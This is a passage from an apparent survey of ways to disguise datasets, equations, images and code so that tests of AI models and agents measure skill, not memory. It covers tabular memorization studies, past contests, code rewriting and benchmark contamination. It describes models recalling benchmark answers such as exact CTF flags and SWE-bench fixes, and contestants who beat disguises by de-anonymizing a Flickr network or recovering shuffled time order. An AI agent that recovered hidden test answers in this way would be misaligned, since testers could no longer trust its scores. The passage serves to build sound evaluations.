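Later work has repeated the memorization tests more often than the accuracy experiment. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) ran the four tests on six open models, including several sizes of Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. None of the models completed a single random row of Adult, and none completed more than 12 of 250 rows of Titanic. On Iris, they completed between 1 and 182 rows. Most of these models are small, and small models tend to memorize less.

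Silvestri and colleagues suspected that exact reproduction was too strict a test. They wrote an easier one, in which the model sees a row with some values hidden and tries to pick the right values from five options, so a model that guesses will be right 20% of the time. They then asked the same questions about altered copies of each table. In one copy, they resampled each column independently from its own values, which roughly preserves how often each value occurs but destroys the relations among columns. In another, they swapped each category for a different one and mirrored each number within its range, so that x becomes max + min − x. In a third, they renamed the columns f1, f2 and so on, replaced categories with codes, and left the dataset's name out of the prompt.

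On the real Adult table, Llama 70B chose correctly 72% of the time. It scored 57% on the resampled copy, 23% on the mirrored one and 19% on the renamed one, where its whole advantage disappeared. Nothing in a resampled row helps to predict the hidden value, so to score 57% the model must have relied on knowing which values are common, for example that most people report no capital losses. That leaves 15 points to be explained by memory of particular rows and by ordinary inference, such as that a husband is unlikely to be 17.

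Renaming had a different effect on a table of credit card customers. Llama 70B scored 39% on the real version and 68% on the renamed one. Scores also rose for three of the other five models but fell for the two largest Qwen models, in one case from 81% to 53%. It isn't clear why renaming should help. But all six models scored well above chance on the renamed copy, so the hidden values must be predictable from their relations to the other columns, which renaming does not change.

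Silvestri and colleagues count a dataset as contaminated if a model beats random guessing on the real version. By this standard, they found contamination in four of eight public datasets: Adult, Titanic, Iris and the credit card table. The standard is low, since a person who had never seen Adult could meet it with general knowledge. Still, not every old dataset meets it, and they found no contamination in a table of mushrooms that has been public since 1981. They point out that their test can't show that a model has never seen a table.

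A more recent model recognized some tables with much less help. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 by leaving an entire class out of the labeled examples. For Iris, this might mean showing the model every flower of two species and asking it to label the flowers of the third. A program that learns only from the rows it has seen would score zero, because none of them contain the missing label. Claude recovered the labels almost perfectly for Iris and a table of breast cancer measurements, and largely recovered them for Wine and a table of banknotes.

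Garnelo and Czarnecki take this as direct evidence of memorization, but a guess could produce the same result. They state in their standard prompt that the labels are whole numbers starting from 0, so a model that has seen only the labels 1 and 2 might well answer 0 for rows unlike any it has seen. The same guess was available in several other two-class datasets, such as one of sonar echoes, and the test did not flag them. This weighs against the guessing explanation, although the classes in those datasets may be harder to tell apart.

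If memory is the right explanation, the result suggests that renaming columns may not be enough to hide a dataset. In Garnelo and Czarnecki's main runs, the columns had numbers instead of names and the prompt did not identify the dataset. The hidden-class test seems to have used the same format, so Claude would have recognized these tables from the values alone. A smaller example with GPT-4o suggests that a model can even recover the original column names. *Tabmemcheck*, the software that Bordt and colleagues released with their tests, can show a model a few rows and prompt it for the column names. According to *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025), GPT-4o accurately recovered the names in a table about heart disease, including unusual ones such as "ST_Slope".

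*The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that contamination matters most where column names or categories carry meaning. This fits the results for Adult better than those for Claude. Both could be true if weaker models need the names as a cue and stronger ones don't. The same paper examined five evaluations of language models on tables and found that none had checked for contamination, although one used 169 Kaggle datasets, including Titanic.

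Garnelo and Czarnecki's other experiments, on 11 datasets that they did not consider memorized, help to show which changes preserve a task. Rounding every value to one decimal place made no difference to Claude or to eight conventional methods. They also tried a much stronger operation, in which each new column is a random mixture of all the old ones:

new column k = r₁ₖ × column 1 + r₂ₖ × column 2 + … + r_dₖ × column d.

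Mixing erases every original value and every column's meaning, but it roughly preserves how far apart the rows are. The conventional methods' performance held steady or improved as the number of mixed columns grew. Claude, which had to answer without running code, got worse, and with 16 or more columns it usually did no better than always naming the most common class. An agent would not have this difficulty, because it could run one of the conventional methods. Garnelo and Czarnecki used mixing to study why language models struggle with wide tables, but it could also serve as a disguise. Its drawback is that a solver can no longer use any recipe that depends on a particular column.

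### Renaming the variables in an equation

Renaming has also been a standard precaution in equation discovery, where the solver receives measurements and must find the formula behind them. Names are strong hints here. If the data describe a population with limited food, a solver may think of the logistic equation,

dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K),

before looking at a single number. If the population is called x₀, the solver has to infer the equation from how x₀ changes.

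*LLM-ACES* (Abhyankar, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such hints matter. It used ODEBench, a set of 63 systems of equations that describe change over time, and an anonymized version with generic labels, no scientific vocabulary and the same numbers. An open model, Qwen3-32B, proposed equations for 100 rounds and received the best equation so far and its error in each round. It recovered 17 of the 63 systems exactly under their usual names and only 2 after anonymization. On a separate set of 120 physics formulas, the Feynman problems, it recovered 31 with the names left in.

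The error showed a similar but less clear difference. It quickly fell to almost zero on both named collections, but leveled off at about 10⁻⁴ of the normalized scale on anonymized ODEBench. Because that is still a close fit, a tester who looked only at the error might have thought that anonymization did little harm, even though the model was no longer finding the right formulas.

The main experiment in the same paper suggests that the anonymized equations could still be recovered from the data, at least with well-chosen measurements. Qwen3-32B only proposed which operations an equation might contain, such as sines or exponentials. A conventional program fitted the equations and requested new measurements where the candidates disagreed. This combination found the correct form of 69% of the component equations on anonymized ODEBench. A version that requested extra data but used no language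 model found 62%. So Qwen3-32B had depended on the names when working alone.

Abhyankar and colleagues attribute the difference to recall of known equations. Some of it may instead come from legitimate scientific knowledge, since a chemist would also do worse without knowing that the variables were concentrations.

### Pictures and text

An image dataset's folders and files may have revealing names, but even after these are changed, the pictures themselves can identify it. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, describes a game called "Name That Dataset", in which the player says which of 12 research collections a picture came from. A simple classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing.

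Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He repeated the test with a modern neural network in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024). They chose three huge collections of web images that one might expect to look much alike. The network picked the right collection for 84.7% of pictures it had not seen in training. Boya Zeng, Yida Yin and Zhuang Liu then looked for the cause in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024). They trained new classifiers on only the pictures' outlines, depth maps or written captions. These classifiers still did much better than chance, so no single feature, such as color or fine texture, was responsible.

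The classifiers had trained on many labeled pictures from each collection. Their success shows that the pictures contain enough information to identify their source, although a language model might not notice it unprompted. The result also suggests that cropping or recoloring a famous image dataset is unlikely to remove every clue. Heavier edits can damage the task. For example, mirroring is harmless in a photograph of a dog but puts the heart on the wrong side in a chest X-ray.

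A tester can paraphrase each row of a text dataset in the same way as a task statement, but whether this is safe depends on the label. A news article about football is still about football after a paraphrase. If the task is to grade students' essays, a language model that rewrites them will probably also correct the mistakes that the grades depend on.

### What each operation removes

Testers can combine most of these operations, as Bordt and colleagues did. The table lists what each one does by itself.

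| Operation | What it removes | What it leaves | How it can damage the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the rows | The order that lets a model continue the file | Every row and its label | Fails when order matters, as in a price series |
| Replace names and identification numbers | Often the most distinctive value in a row | All other values | Loses signals such as shared surnames |
| Change digits by about 1% | Exact matches with stored rows | Approximate values and correlations | Can corrupt codes, such as 0 for "missing" |
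| Round the numbers | Long decimals that occur in only one row | Approximate values and correlations | Can erase small but useful differences |
| Rename columns but keep their meaning | The exact header | Meaning, units and values | Little risk if the new names are clear |
| Rename columns X1, X2 and code the categories | The stated meaning | Numeric values and the frequency of each category | Deprives the solver of ordinary knowledge |
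| Standardize the numbers | Units and familiar ranges | The ranking within each column and the correlations | Hides physical limits and natural thresholds |
| Exchange categories and mirror numbers | The true meaning, replaced by a false one | Which values occur together, once translated | Turns ordinary knowledge into a handicap |
| Mix the columns at random | Individual columns and their values | Approximate distances between rows | Disables any recipe based on a particular column |
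| Resample each column separately | The relations among columns | How common each value is | Destroys the task, so it is useful only as a control |
| Crop, mirror or recolor images | Exact pixels | Subject matter and much of the style | Can change the correct label |
| Paraphrase rows of text | Exact wording | Topic and most of the content | Fails when the label depends on the wording |

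## Disguised datasets in contests between people

Contest organizers were hiding the sources of datasets long before language models could process tables. Contestants trained programs on the full data, as an agent would, whereas GPT-4 in the experiments above had to label rows directly. Some contestants later explained how they had worked out where a disguised dataset came from.

### Hiding datasets from specialists

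In 2003, Isabelle Guyon and several colleagues ran a contest in connection with the machine learning conference NIPS on selecting the useful columns from very wide tables. It attracted 78 research groups. Four of the five datasets came from real problems, such as drug discovery and digit recognition. As Guyon, Gunn and colleagues explain in *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, the organizers kept the identity of the datasets and columns secret during the contest so that researchers who already knew the data would not have an advantage.

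They also added decoy columns, an operation that the table above doesn't include. Each decoy held random values that resembled those of a real column but had no relation to the label. Decoys made up 30% to 96% of the columns in each dataset. The decoys mainly tested whether a program could discard useless columns, but they also helped hide where the data came from, since a solver could no longer recognize a table by its number of columns.

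Decoys seem to do little harm to a strong solver. The winning team's program used 80% of the columns on average, almost half of them decoys, and still had the lowest error. But the organizers did not run a version without decoys, so we can't tell how much the decoys hurt performance. The organizers checked for contestants who used more columns than they declared, but not for contestants who recognized the data.

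### The same problems with and without their meaning

A later contest by Guyon and her colleagues came closer to measuring how much a disguise hinders contestants. According to *Agnostic learning vs. prior knowledge challenge* (2007), it had two tracks. Contestants in the prior knowledge track received the raw data and as much information about it as possible. Those in the agnostic track received only a table of numbers, without knowing what the columns meant. The raw data sometimes came in a different form, such as the positions of each molecule's atoms in the drug discovery problem.

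The five datasets had the code names ADA, GINA, HIVA, NOVA and SYLVA. ADA was Adult, the census table from the previous section. HIVA probably came from the US National Cancer Institute's screening of compounds against the AIDS virus, which Guyon and colleagues cite in their analysis of the contest. GINA contained handwritten digits, NOVA text, and SYLVA ecological data.

The agnostic version of Adult is still available on OpenML, a website for sharing datasets. In its description, *ada_agnostic*, Guyon (2014) explains that the organizers turned 14 original columns, such as age and marital status, into 48 numeric ones. Of these, 41 contain only two values, presumably because the organizers split each categorical column into several yes-or-no columns.

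This recoding removed the names but left some telling counts. Six columns have more than two values, matching the six numeric columns in Adult. One of the six has exactly 16 values, matching Adult's 16 education levels. About a quarter of the people are high earners in both versions. Someone who knew Adult well could probably have guessed the source from these counts alone. That would not have spoiled the contest, since the other track offered the raw data.

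The table shows how much knowing what the data meant helped. It gives the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates on the two classes, in percent. Escalante, Montes and Sucar, who had entered the contest, report these figures in *Particle Swarm Model Selection* (2009). The last column gives the results of a program they ran after the contest.

| Dataset | Subject | Best overall entry with meaning | Best agnostic entry for each dataset | Later agnostic program |
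|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADA | Census records | 17.0 | 16.60 | 16.86 |
| GINA | Handwritten digits | 2.33 | 3.39 | 2.41 |
| HIVA | Drug discovery | 27.1 | 28.27 | 28.01 |
| NOVA | Text | 4.71 | 4.56 | 5.27 |
| SYLVA | Ecology | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| *Average* | | *10.35* | *10.68* | *10.63* |

Knowing what the data meant made the clearest difference on GINA, where the entry that used this knowledge had nearly a third fewer errors than the best agnostic entry. It helped a little on HIVA and hardly at all on SYLVA. On ADA and NOVA, the agnostic entries did slightly better. The comparison somewhat favors the agnostic track, because its column combines the best entry for each dataset while the other column comes from a single submission.

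The later program almost closed the gap on GINA. It searched automatically through combinations of data preparation, column selection and model type, and needed about 31 hours of computing for all five datasets. Escalante and colleagues had an advantage over the original contestants because their toolkit now included methods that had done well in the contest.

Guyon's view seems to have shifted as the entries came in. In March 2007, when she announced that the contest would continue until August, she wrote that initial results favored contestants who used domain knowledge (Guyon, 2007, *IJCNN 2007 Agnostic Learning vs. Prior Knowledge challenge*). In the final assessment, *Analysis of the IJCNN 2007 agnostic learning versus prior knowledge challenge*, Guyon, Saffari and colleagues (2008) wrote that building such knowledge into the columns "is very time consuming and seldom leads to significant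 improvements". Simple methods that exploit regularities in the data, such as smoothing, did help.

If a solver can train a program, removing the meaning from a table may reduce its performance much less than it reduced GPT-4's in Bordt and colleagues' experiment. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to disguise a table.

The effect of the disguise may still be too large for a leaderboard. On the contest's website, only 0.8 percentage points separated the first-ranked entry, with an average error of 10.35%, from the tenth, with 11.15%. The effect could also be larger today for some kinds of data. Modern image programs rely on information about which pixels are next to each other, and a contestant who receives unnamed columns doesn't have it. On a problem like GINA, hiding the arrangement of the pixels would therefore prevent contestants from using much of the best current method.

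### Matching an anonymous network to Flickr

Contestants in the agnostic track had little reason to look for the source of the data, but those in a Kaggle contest that ran from November 2010 to January 2011 had much to gain from finding it. The data came from a social network. It had 1.1 million accounts and 7.2 million links, each showing that one account followed another. The organizers had set aside 4,480 real links and mixed them with the same number of fake ones, and contestants had to estimate which were real.

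To prevent cheating, the organizers replaced the account names with random numbers. But during the contest, someone revealed on the forum that the network was Flickr, a photo-sharing site where anyone could look up who followed whom. Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011), in *Link Prediction by De-anonymization*, describe how they used this to win against 118 other teams. They downloaded a large part of Flickr's network, covering 9.1 million accounts, and then worked out which Flickr account each number stood for.

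They began with the most popular accounts, because an account that many people follow in one copy of the network should also have many followers in the other. Of the 30 most popular accounts in each copy, 27 were the same. To find out which corresponded to which, the team calculated how much the followers of any two popular accounts overlapped. If X and Y are the sets of followers,

similarity = |X ∩ Y| / √(|X| × |Y|),

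where the numerator is the number of followers they share. Suppose two accounts in the contest data have a similarity of 0.4. The corresponding accounts on Flickr should then also have a similarity of about 0.4. The team put these numbers in two grids, one for each copy of the network, and matched ten accounts by eye. (They later wrote a program that could do the same automatically.)

These ten accounts were enough to start a chain reaction. For each remaining account, the program looked at the neighbors that it had already matched and searched Flickr for the account whose matched neighbors were most similar, using the same formula. If an account had three matched neighbors in each copy and two of them were the same, for example, the similarity was 2/√(3 × 3), or 0.67. The program accepted a match if it met three conditions:

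- at least four matched neighbors in common
- a similarity of at least 0.5
- a lead of at least 0.2 over the next best candidate.

Every accepted match gave the program more neighbors to use for the next one. After a few hours on an ordinary laptop, it had matched about 120,000 accounts, and 99.3% of the matches that the team could later check were correct. After another 20 minutes with looser conditions, it had matched about 80% of the accounts in the test set. The program could look up a test link only if it had matched the accounts at both ends, which it had done for 64.7% of the test links.

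The team used stricter matches for its final entry and added a vote. When an account had several possible matches, the program looked up all the resulting pairs on Flickr and gave an answer only if the results agreed. A conventional prediction program handled the remaining cases.

| Method | Share of test links | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up directly | 57.0% | 98.7% correct |
| Unanimous vote | 18.7% | 98.1% correct |
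| Conventional prediction | 24.3% | AUC of 0.881 |

AUC is the probability that the program ranks a random real link above a random fake one. Narayanan and colleagues reached an overall AUC of 0.981, compared with 0.969 for the second-place team, which used prediction alone. This closed more than a third of the gap between the second-place team's score and a perfect score of 1.

The winners were probably not the best at the task the contest was meant to test. Their conventional program scored 0.953 on the full test set, and that score was inflated because they had trained the program partly on test links they had looked up. Without the matching, they would presumably have finished behind the second-place team. Once they had a clear lead, they told the organizers what they were doing and offered to withdraw, but the organizers let them continue.

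Slightly altering the data would not have protected the disguise either. The organizers had copied the network in June 2010, about six months before the team did. About 7% of the links that the team found between comparable accounts had appeared since then, and about 2% of the organizers' links had disappeared. The team's method would probably still work if a tester made random changes on this scale.

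### Putting shuffled time back in order

A disguise can also fail without an outside copy to compare the data with. In a later Kaggle contest, the trading firm Optiver gave contestants ten minutes of trading data for a stock and asked them to predict its volatility over the next ten. Volatility here means

σ = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²),

where each r is the change in the logarithm of the price from one update to the next.

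Optiver numbered the time windows and shuffled the numbers so that they were not in chronological order. According to a notebook adapted from Optiver's own, *Optiver Realized Volatility Prediction*, each number refers to the same window for every stock. Contestants could therefore compare stocks within a window but were not supposed to know which windows came before or after it. The order would have helped them predict volatility, which tends to persist from one hour to the next.

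The winner still recovered the order by using the tick size, the smallest amount by which a price can change, according to a 91st-place contestant's write-up, also called *Optiver Realized Volatility Prediction*. Suppose a stock moves in steps of one cent and an organizer hides its price by dividing every value by the price at the start of the window. If the stock started at $50, the smallest step becomes 0.01/50, or 0.0002. If it started at $100, the smallest step becomes 0.0001. A contestant can therefore calculate the starting price from the step.

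Once the prices are known, the windows can presumably be ordered so that prices change gradually from one to the next. One stock may return to the same price many times, but a large group of stocks will rarely all do so at the same time. So the shared window numbers, which made it possible to compare stocks, would also have made the order easier to recover.

It isn't clear how much this improved the winner's score, since winning entries usually combine many ideas. The contestant in 91st place didn't use it, so it wasn't necessary for a respectable result.

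### Clues that the task depends on

In both Kaggle contests, the clue was closely tied to what contestants had to predict. The Flickr accounts were recognizable from the pattern of links, which a contest about predicting links needs. Optiver could have blurred the small price steps, but volatility is calculated from small price changes, so blurring would have distorted the answers too. Column names and account names are easier to remove because a program can make predictions without them. A later section explains more formally why properties like the link pattern and the price steps survive a disguise.

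Narayanan and colleagues recovered the answers, while the Optiver winner recovered information that made a better method possible, such as using the volatility of the previous window, but still had to train a program to make predictions. A check only for copied answers would miss the Optiver winner's advantage.

The Flickr attack also relied on learning the source from the forum and downloading the original data, both of which a disguised test might prevent. An agent might instead recognize the problem from memory, but without internet access it would have to match the data against whatever it had memorized. This might work for a small table such as Iris, but hardly for a network with millions of links.

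Narayanan and colleagues doubted that organizers could reliably prevent or detect such attacks. A ban on outside data is easy to ignore. The Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, required winners to submit their code for inspection, but a contestant could look up the test answers, use them to tune a complicated model, and submit only the model. A more secure option is differential privacy, which adds enough noise that the released data reveals very little about any one person. For instance, an organizer might release noisy correlations between films instead of individual ratings, but contestants could then use only methods that work with such summaries.

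Narayanan and colleagues did their matching on their own laptop, where the organizers could not see it. Someone testing an agent usually runs it themselves and can record every command, so an attempt to match accounts or reorder time windows would show up in the log.

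## Rewriting code without changing what it does

The contestants in the last section wrote most of their own code, but an agent often starts from someone else's, such as a starter notebook for a Kaggle competition or the code repository for a published paper. A model may have seen that code in training, so a tester who disguises the problem statement and the data may need to disguise the code too.

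A semantics-preserving transformation changes a program's text but not its behavior. Such rewrites can hide a program's origin and help researchers measure how much a model relies on memory. In *Automated Program Repair*, a review of research on software that fixes bugs, Renzullo, Reiter and colleagues (2024) suggested renaming variables and types when testing a model. Later researchers have tried both renaming and much heavier rewriting.

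### Ways to rewrite a training loop

The following Python code, which uses the PyTorch library, trains a program to label pictures:

```python
for epoch in range(10):
    for images, labels in train_loader:
        optimizer.zero_grad()
        loss = criterion(model(images), labels)
        loss.backward()
        optimizer.step()
    print("epoch", epoch, "loss", loss.item())
```

The code goes through the training pictures ten times, in small batches. For each batch, it clears the previous batch's gradients, measures the error of the model's predictions (the loss), calculates new gradients, and uses them to update the model's weights. The gradients show how to change each weight to reduce the loss. The table shows the main ways to rewrite this loop.

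| Transformation | Before | After | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename identifiers | `loss = criterion(model(images), labels)` | `gap = measure(net(batch), targets)` | Files of saved weights often contain the old layer names and may no longer load |
| Reorder independent statements | `zero_grad()`, then the line that computes the loss | The line that computes the loss, then `zero_grad()` | Moving `zero_grad()` one line further, past `backward()`, erases the new gradients, so the model never learns |
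| Swap equivalent loops | `for epoch in range(10):` | `while epoch < 10:`, with `epoch += 1` as the last line | A `continue` statement would skip the last line, and the loop might never end |
| Swap equivalent library calls | `F.cross_entropy(out, labels)` | `F.nll_loss(F.log_softmax(out, dim=1), labels)` | Two calls may have different default settings or round differently |
| Insert dead code | Nothing | `if epoch < 0: print("restart")` | Added code that draws a random number changes every later draw |
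| Restructure functions | The four lines of the inner loop | `train_step(images, labels)`, a new function that contains them | `loss` no longer exists outside the function, so the last line fails |
| Translate to another language | Python: `loss.backward()` | R: `loss$backward()` | Libraries may differ in their default settings and random numbers |

An R translation of this loop would look much like the original because the R library copies PyTorch's design.

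Researchers usually combine several small changes. In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) used nine such changes on Java code. Three replace the names of functions, parameters and variables with synonyms, and the rest change the structure slightly, for example by turning "a > b" into "b < a". The team chose changes that people had rated as natural in an earlier study, because a model might do worse on odd-looking code even if it had never seen the original.

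Renaming has to be consistent. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) distinguishes alpha-renaming from scrambling, which can look alike. Alpha-renaming replaces every occurrence of a name with the same new name, so the program still works. Scrambling picks a random replacement at each occurrence, so `loss` might become `gap` on one line and `rate` on the next. This breaks the link between the line that computes a value and the lines that use it, so a model may do badly on scrambled code simply because the program is broken.

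Automatic tools can also break a program by renaming something defined outside the project. *ObscuraCoder* (2025), which describes a large collection of renamed code, reports that the tool used to produce the collection made this mistake with wildcard imports, which load everything in a library without listing the names. If a training script contains `from torch.nn import *`, such a tool might change the name of PyTorch's `Linear` layer in the script, and Python would then be unable to find the layer.

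### Checking that the behavior is the same

The usual check is to run the project's tests on the rewritten code. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026), for example, keeps a rewritten Java program only if it behaves like the original under the benchmark's tests. For a bug-fixing task, the rewrite must also preserve the bug. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a rewritten repository only if the tests that passed before still pass and the tests that exposed the bug still fail.

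Two programs that pass the same tests may still differ on inputs the tests don't cover. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, used a more demanding method, in which a coding agent writes ten inputs for each function and runs both versions on them. At least eight inputs must work on the original, and together they must exercise 80% of its lines and produce at least two different results. The agent then compares everything the two versions do, including the values they return, the errors they raise and the files they write. This took two to five minutes per function, depending on the language, and the result was clear for about 90% of functions.

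Training code is harder to check because it is partly random. It usually starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so even the original script gives a different result each time unless the tester fixes the random seed, the number that determines all the random draws. Even with a fixed seed, a valid rewrite may draw random numbers in a different order, or add numbers in a different order, which changes how the computer rounds them. Tiny rounding differences can grow over thousands of training steps. A tester who demands identical results will therefore reject some valid rewrites.

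The alternative is to compare average scores over several runs, but this can miss real changes. If the scores of both versions have a standard deviation of s, and the tester runs each version n times, the standard error of the difference is s√(2/n). For a difference of δ to be twice its standard error, the tester needs

n = 8s²/δ².

If the standard deviation is 0.001, it would take about 62 training runs of each version to detect a change of 0.00036, the gap between 123rd and 18th place in the competition mentioned earlier. Few testers could afford that many runs of a large model.

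A quicker check is to give both versions the same weights and the same batch of data, then compare the loss and the gradients after a single step. This would catch a misplaced `zero_grad()`, but not a mistake in the learning rate schedule.

### Comparing old code with new code

If a model fixes a bug in famous code but fails after a harmless rewrite, it may have been relying on memory, or it may have found the rewritten code harder to read. Researchers try to separate these explanations as Sendyka and colleagues did with noisy exercises, by making the same kinds of changes to newer code. They can then calculate the excess loss:

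excess loss = (score on old code − score on old code, rewritten) − (score on new code − score on new code, rewritten).

An excess loss near zero suggests that the rewrite only made the code harder to read, while a large excess loss suggests memorization.

De Koning and colleagues tested seven models on Defects4J, a collection of 854 bugs from well-known Java projects that researchers have used for years. They gave each model the faulty function, a failing test and its error message, and asked ten times for a fix. For each model, they counted only the bugs it had fixed at least once in the original code. All seven models did worse on the rewritten versions, by an average of 4 to 16 percentage points. On one bug, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in all ten attempts with the original function and in none with the rewritten one.

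For comparison, the three strongest models were also tested on GitBug-Java, whose bugs date from 2023. Losses in the table are in percentage points, and a negative loss means the model did better after the rewrite.

| Model | Loss on old bugs | Loss on newer bugs | Excess loss | Newer bugs counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.9 | −0.3 | 5.2 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | −1.8 | 5.8 | 17 |
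| GPT-4o-mini | 5.8 | 8.7 | −2.9 | 15 |

The results for Claude and GPT-4o fit the memorization explanation, but those for GPT-4o-mini are evidence against it. There are so few newer bugs that none of the three models' losses on them is clearly different from zero. The models may also have seen the newer bugs in training, since the training data of all three extends to about the end of the period in which the bugs appeared.

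De Koning and colleagues also looked for a link with familiarity within the old collection by calculating how predictable each original file was to four open models, much as Chan and colleagues did for Kaggle pages. On average, each model's performance dropped most on the files that were most predictable to it. Within the more predictable half, the correlation between predictability and the size of the drop ranged from 0.17 to 0.40 across models. For three of the four models, the drop grew again on the least predictable files. Memory can't easily explain that, so these models probably also had trouble with code that was already strange before it was rewritten.

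### Names carry meaning

Renaming is the easiest transformation to automate, but a drop in performance after renaming is hard to interpret. As with column names, replacing `learning_rate` with `v7` removes information that helps every reader, including those who have never seen the program. Even machine-made names can be informative. Ghidra, a tool that reconstructs source code from compiled programs, gives variables names with prefixes that show their types, and the alpha-renaming in *A Memorization Floor* removes this information.

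Chen and colleagues ran into this problem in the most detailed of these experiments. They rewrote tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bugs and requests from popular Python projects. For each task, an agent has to find and change the right code in a whole repository. According to Meeus and colleagues, OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of the benchmark's fixes almost word for word.

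Chen and colleagues made four kinds of changes. They had a language model reword each bug description. They replaced the project's own names, including those of files and folders, with other plausible words. They shuffled the order of functions within files, while keeping each definition before any code that needs it at load time. They also had an agent rewrite the code near the bug. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved.

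| Version of the task | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6 | 46.8 | 72.8 |
| Description reworded | 44.6 | 46.8 | 70.8 |
| Names replaced | 37.2 | 40.4 | 66.8 |
| Functions reordered | 43.0 | 43.4 | 72.0 |
| Code near the bug rewritten | 43.4 | 44.6 | 70.0 |
| All four changes | 36.2 | 35.6 | 66.8 |

Replacing the names reduced performance the most, and it accounts for nearly all of the drop for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek. Rewording the description barely reduced performance, consistent with what Chan and colleagues found on Kaggle problems two years earlier.

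The new names can also mislead. In the team's example, `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, which wrongly suggests that the code deals with ledgers rather than database queries. Such a name would also slow down a programmer new to the project. De Koning and colleagues used synonyms, which keep the meaning, and found that renaming alone rarely hurt performance, with Gemma 2 the main exception. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the contrast suggests that some of the performance loss in the table occurs because the new names don't keep the original meaning.

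To test whether the rewritten tasks were just harder, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.3%) both before and after all four changes. Its score on the old tasks had fallen by 11.2 points, so the excess loss is also 11.2 points. The result isn't conclusive, because the model lost about a quarter of its successes on the old tasks, and a similar loss on the new ones would be only about five tasks, which chance could hide.

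How much work the agent did is stronger evidence. The rewriting increased actions per task by 76% on the old tasks, compared with 8% on the new ones. Most of the extra actions on the old tasks went into finding and reading code. In one task from Django, a tool for building websites, an agent went straight to the right files in the original repository and finished after 37 actions. After the rewrite, it needed 217 actions to reach the same fix.

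That agent may have known Django's code well without remembering the fix. Such knowledge of a popular project is a real skill, and renaming keeps the agent from using it, along with any memory of the answer. Chen and colleagues tested separately for memory of the answers. They revealed each bug's description piece by piece, without the repository, and asked people to judge what the model could add. For more than 65% of tasks, each model supplied some specific detail it had not yet been given, such as the name of the file to change. An expert on Django might manage that too. But for more than 18% of tasks, the models recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests, which is much harder to explain as general knowledge.

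A more direct measure is to count the old names in the agent's own code. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) renamed 5, 10 or 19 of a library's functions and other symbols, gave the agent the new names, and checked whether it used the new name, the old name, both, or an invented one. An agent that writes `QuerySet` in a repository that contains only `LedgerSuite` must have got the name from memory. The measure also works when the agent's program doesn't run. Such failures were common after heavy renaming and made pass rates useless.

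This test can miss a model that recognizes the code and still writes the new names correctly. A tester could instead ask the model to restore the original names, but *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) points out that a model may recover a name either because it recognizes the code or because it has worked out what the code does. For example, a model that has never seen the code might still guess that a number that shrinks the updates in a training loop was called `learning_rate`.

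### Recall without the program

Another approach is to withhold the program altogether. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does this with security puzzles in which the solver analyzes a compiled program to find hidden text, called the flag. It uses 27 puzzles from picoCTF, a student contest, and 61 harder ones from the NYU-CTF collection. Solutions to many such puzzles are online.

They first asked each model for the flag, giving it only the puzzle's description. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the exact flag for two of the 27 picoCTF puzzles (7.4%) and at least four consecutive characters of the flag for 25.9%. GPT-5 also had partial matches on 25.9% but gave no complete flags. On NYU-CTF, no model gave a complete flag, and none had partial matches on more than 3.3% of the puzzles. An exact flag is strong evidence of memorization because a model could hardly guess it. A four-character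 match could be luck, particularly if the flag contains a word related to the puzzle.

Benkraouda and colleagues then renamed the puzzles or paraphrased their descriptions, leaving the compiled programs unchanged, and reran the agents on the puzzles they had already solved. No model lost more than 5 percentage points on picoCTF. On NYU-CTF, Opus 4.7 lost 8 points under either change, the coding model Codex lost 19 after renaming and 13 after paraphrasing, and GPT-5 lost 30 after renaming and 25 after paraphrasing. If the agents had solved the puzzles from memory, one would expect the larger losses on picoCTF, where the models had recalled some flags.

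The likely reason is how the team selected the puzzles. An agent that can solve a puzzle half the time will sometimes succeed on the first try and fail on the second, even if nothing has changed. Because the team kept only the puzzles an agent had solved in a single first attempt, the second score could only stay the same or fall. This matters most when success is unreliable, as it was on NYU-CTF, where GPT-5 had solved 39% of the puzzles, compared with 89% on picoCTF. Running the agents again on the unchanged puzzles would have shown how much of the loss was due to chance. De Koning and colleagues also counted only bugs that a model had fixed before, but they made ten attempts at each, so their results have a milder form of the same bias.

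The small losses on picoCTF don't rule out memory either, since a model can use a remembered solution once it recognizes the puzzle from the program itself.

### When contamination raises scores

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked in *Contamination Means Overestimation?* whether it matters which part of a test a model has seen. For example, a model may have seen a piece of code without its description, both in separate files, or both together.

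The researchers used the published training data of two large models, LLaMA and StarCoder, to select code the models had been trained on. Each experiment compared a model's results on 100 pieces of this code with its results on copies in which names had been changed, for example from `fieldName` to `fieldIdentifier`. The models had to write code from a description, describe code, or translate it into another programming language. Scores on the original and renamed code did not differ significantly when the training data contained only a test's input, only its output, or both separately. When the training data contained the input and output together, scores were 6% to 22% higher on the original code.

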